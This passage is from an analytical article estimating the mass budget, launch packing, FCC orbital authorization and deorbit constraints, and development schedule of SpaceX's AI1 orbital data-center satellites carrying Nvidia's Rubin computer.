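An array that light is difficult but physically possible to build. Silicon cells 0.13 mm thick weigh about 0.3 kg per square meter, and a glass cover 0.1 mm thick adds 0.25. Allowing another 0.25 for the backing, adhesive and wiring brings the blanket to 0.8 kg per square meter, or 480 kg for 600 square meters. That leaves about 100 kg for the booms, hinges and motors of two 35-meter wings if the middle estimate of the cooling system's mass is right, and 270 kg if the lowest is. SpaceX could save weight with thinner glass, but radiation would then damage the cells more.

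If the array weighed 1.5 kg per square meter, as assumed earlier for a blanket and its supports, its mass would be 900 kg and the satellite's would be 2.46 tons. AI1 would then provide 61 kilowatts of peak compute per ton instead of 70, which is respectable for a first version. The 3-ton satellite in SpaceX's May letter to the FCC could carry an array that produces 150 watts per kilogram, even with the heaviest cooling system.

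The mass budget also suggests which power figure SpaceX used to get 70 kilowatts per ton. If it used the average compute load, the satellite would weigh 1.71 tons. But even the lightest array, cooling system and battery, with only 250 kg for everything else, add up to 1.81 tons. SpaceX therefore most likely divided the 150-kilowatt figure by the mass.

### The budget after the July increase

The calculation below for the more powerful satellite uses Musk's July average of 160 kilowatts, which produces 179 kilowatts of heat, and the 210-kilowatt array and 158-square-meter radiator that Engadget reported in August. It assumes the compute module still weighs 0.5 tons, because Nvidia's figure is for the Rubin computer that prompted the increase in power.

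With Forethought's values, the cooling system weighs between 0.50 and 1.05 tons. At 5 kg per square meter of radiator, it weighs 0.79 tons. The same 0.16-ton battery can supply a ten-minute peak if its cells can discharge fast enough. The allowance for everything else rises to 0.40 tons to cover heavier power electronics and cabling.

| Array, 210 kW | Array mass | Light cooling, 0.50 t | Middle, 0.79 t | Heavy, 1.05 t |
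|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W/kg | 0.84 t | 2.40 t | 2.69 t | 2.95 t |
| 150 W/kg | 1.40 t | 2.96 t | 3.25 t | 3.51 t |
| 100 W/kg | 2.10 t | 3.66 t | 3.95 t | 4.21 t |

None of these combinations fits in 2.14 tons, so the satellite must have become heavier. How hard it is to build depends on what SpaceX now means by 70 kilowatts per ton. If the figure refers to the array's output, it implies a 3.0-ton satellite, and the array must reach about 180 watts per kilogram with the middle cooling system. If it refers to the battery-assisted peak, it implies 3.6 tons, and about 120 watts per kilogram is enough. NASA's survey includes much smaller arrays that reach that level.

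Under the second definition, SpaceX could keep advertising 70 kilowatts per ton while the satellite became less efficient at its normal load. A 3.6-ton satellite would provide 45 kilowatts of average compute per ton, compared with 56 for the 2.14-ton June design.

The smaller computer saves room in the rocket. It takes up a third of the volume of a full rack, or about 0.6 cubic meters, which is 1.3 cubic meters less than the earlier packing estimates assumed. The same cargo bay would fit about 45 of the June satellites instead of 39, or about 36 of the enlarged ones instead of 31. A Starship carrying 100 tons would then reach its weight limit, at 33 satellites of 3 tons each, before it ran out of room.

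### Orbits in the FCC authorization

The FCC approved part of SpaceX's application on 25 November and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) gives the altitudes as 500 to 1,002 km, though SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 km. Szondy also describes satellites 70 to 75 meters long, a range that includes both the wingspan SpaceX published in June and the slightly larger one reported in October.

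Above 600 km, SpaceX still has to satisfy the FCC about how it will dispose of dead satellites. This affects four of the six proposed altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The other two must be the bands between 550 and 585 km, which SpaceX added in May and planned to fill first.

SpaceX calculated in May that drag alone would bring down a dead AI1 from 585 km within 1.9 years. Scaling that result by air density at average solar activity gives roughly 12 years from 700 km and more than a century from 900 km. FCC rules generally allow five years, which a satellite with failed thrusters could meet only below about 650 km.

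A working 3-ton satellite needs only about 40 kg of propellant to lower itself from 900 to 300 km, using an electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 25 km per second. Above 650 km, the disposal plan therefore depends mainly on how reliable the thrusters, power supply and controls are, since spare propellant doesn't help once they fail.

The first satellites will probably fly lower than the 600 km used in the calculations so far. At 575 km the air is about one and a half times as dense, which raises the propellant needed to resist drag for five years from 13 to 19 kg. Engadget's figure of 98 percent sunlight requires an altitude of about 900 km, so SpaceX can't rely on that much sunlight until the FCC accepts the disposal plan.

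The authorization puts little time pressure on the engineers, because the first deployment deadline is 25 November 2033. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes this as the date for the first satellite. The 3,000 kg mass in the May letter is still the best official guide to the size of the satellite SpaceX intends to launch.

### What exists and what will fly in 2027

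The computer is further along than the rest of the satellite. Nvidia began shipping the ground version of the Rubin rack earlier in 2026, so the processors and their software are already in use. Nvidia has shown renderings and a peak performance figure for Kyber Galaxy itself, but GeekRadar found nothing in the public design notes reporting sustained performance on an operating satellite.

SpaceX has flown smaller hardware similar to AI1's other parts. The 52 Starlink V3 satellites that reached orbit on Starship in September and November carry the solar arrays that AI1's will be based on. Neither company has published test results for a full-size AI1 array, for the unfolding radiator, or for the computer and its cooling loop running together in a vacuum. Engineers can test the last of these in a vacuum chamber before launch.

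Notebookcheck reported in July that the first AI1 prototypes would launch in early 2027. In a 24 August post that KOCPC reproduces, Musk said the Rubin computer for space would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and reach "significant scale in 2028". If both dates hold, the prototypes will fly without the finished Kyber Galaxy. SpaceX hasn't said what they will carry, but they could still test the arrays, radiator and pointing with heaters or a smaller computer in its place. Nvidia also plans a version of Kyber Galaxy with the performance of its four-GPU NVL4 system, which would draw roughly 13 kilowatts if it used as much power per GPU as the ground rack.

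Musk's August schedule is later than the one he gave in June, when he hoped to be launching a gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027. Nvidia still gave 2027 for the first launch in its December announcement, but TechSpot notes that the company offers the product on a "when-and-if-available" basis and has set no firm delivery date.

Glenn Canales (2026) of Satellite Insights expects a pilot fleet at most, citing launch capacity, cooling and the short life of AI chips. He used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that petitioned the FCC in the case. By his count, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 33 of the enlarged 3-ton satellites, they would add about 0.8 gigawatts of average compute a year, slightly less than Musk's first goal, and leave no flights for Starlink or anything else.
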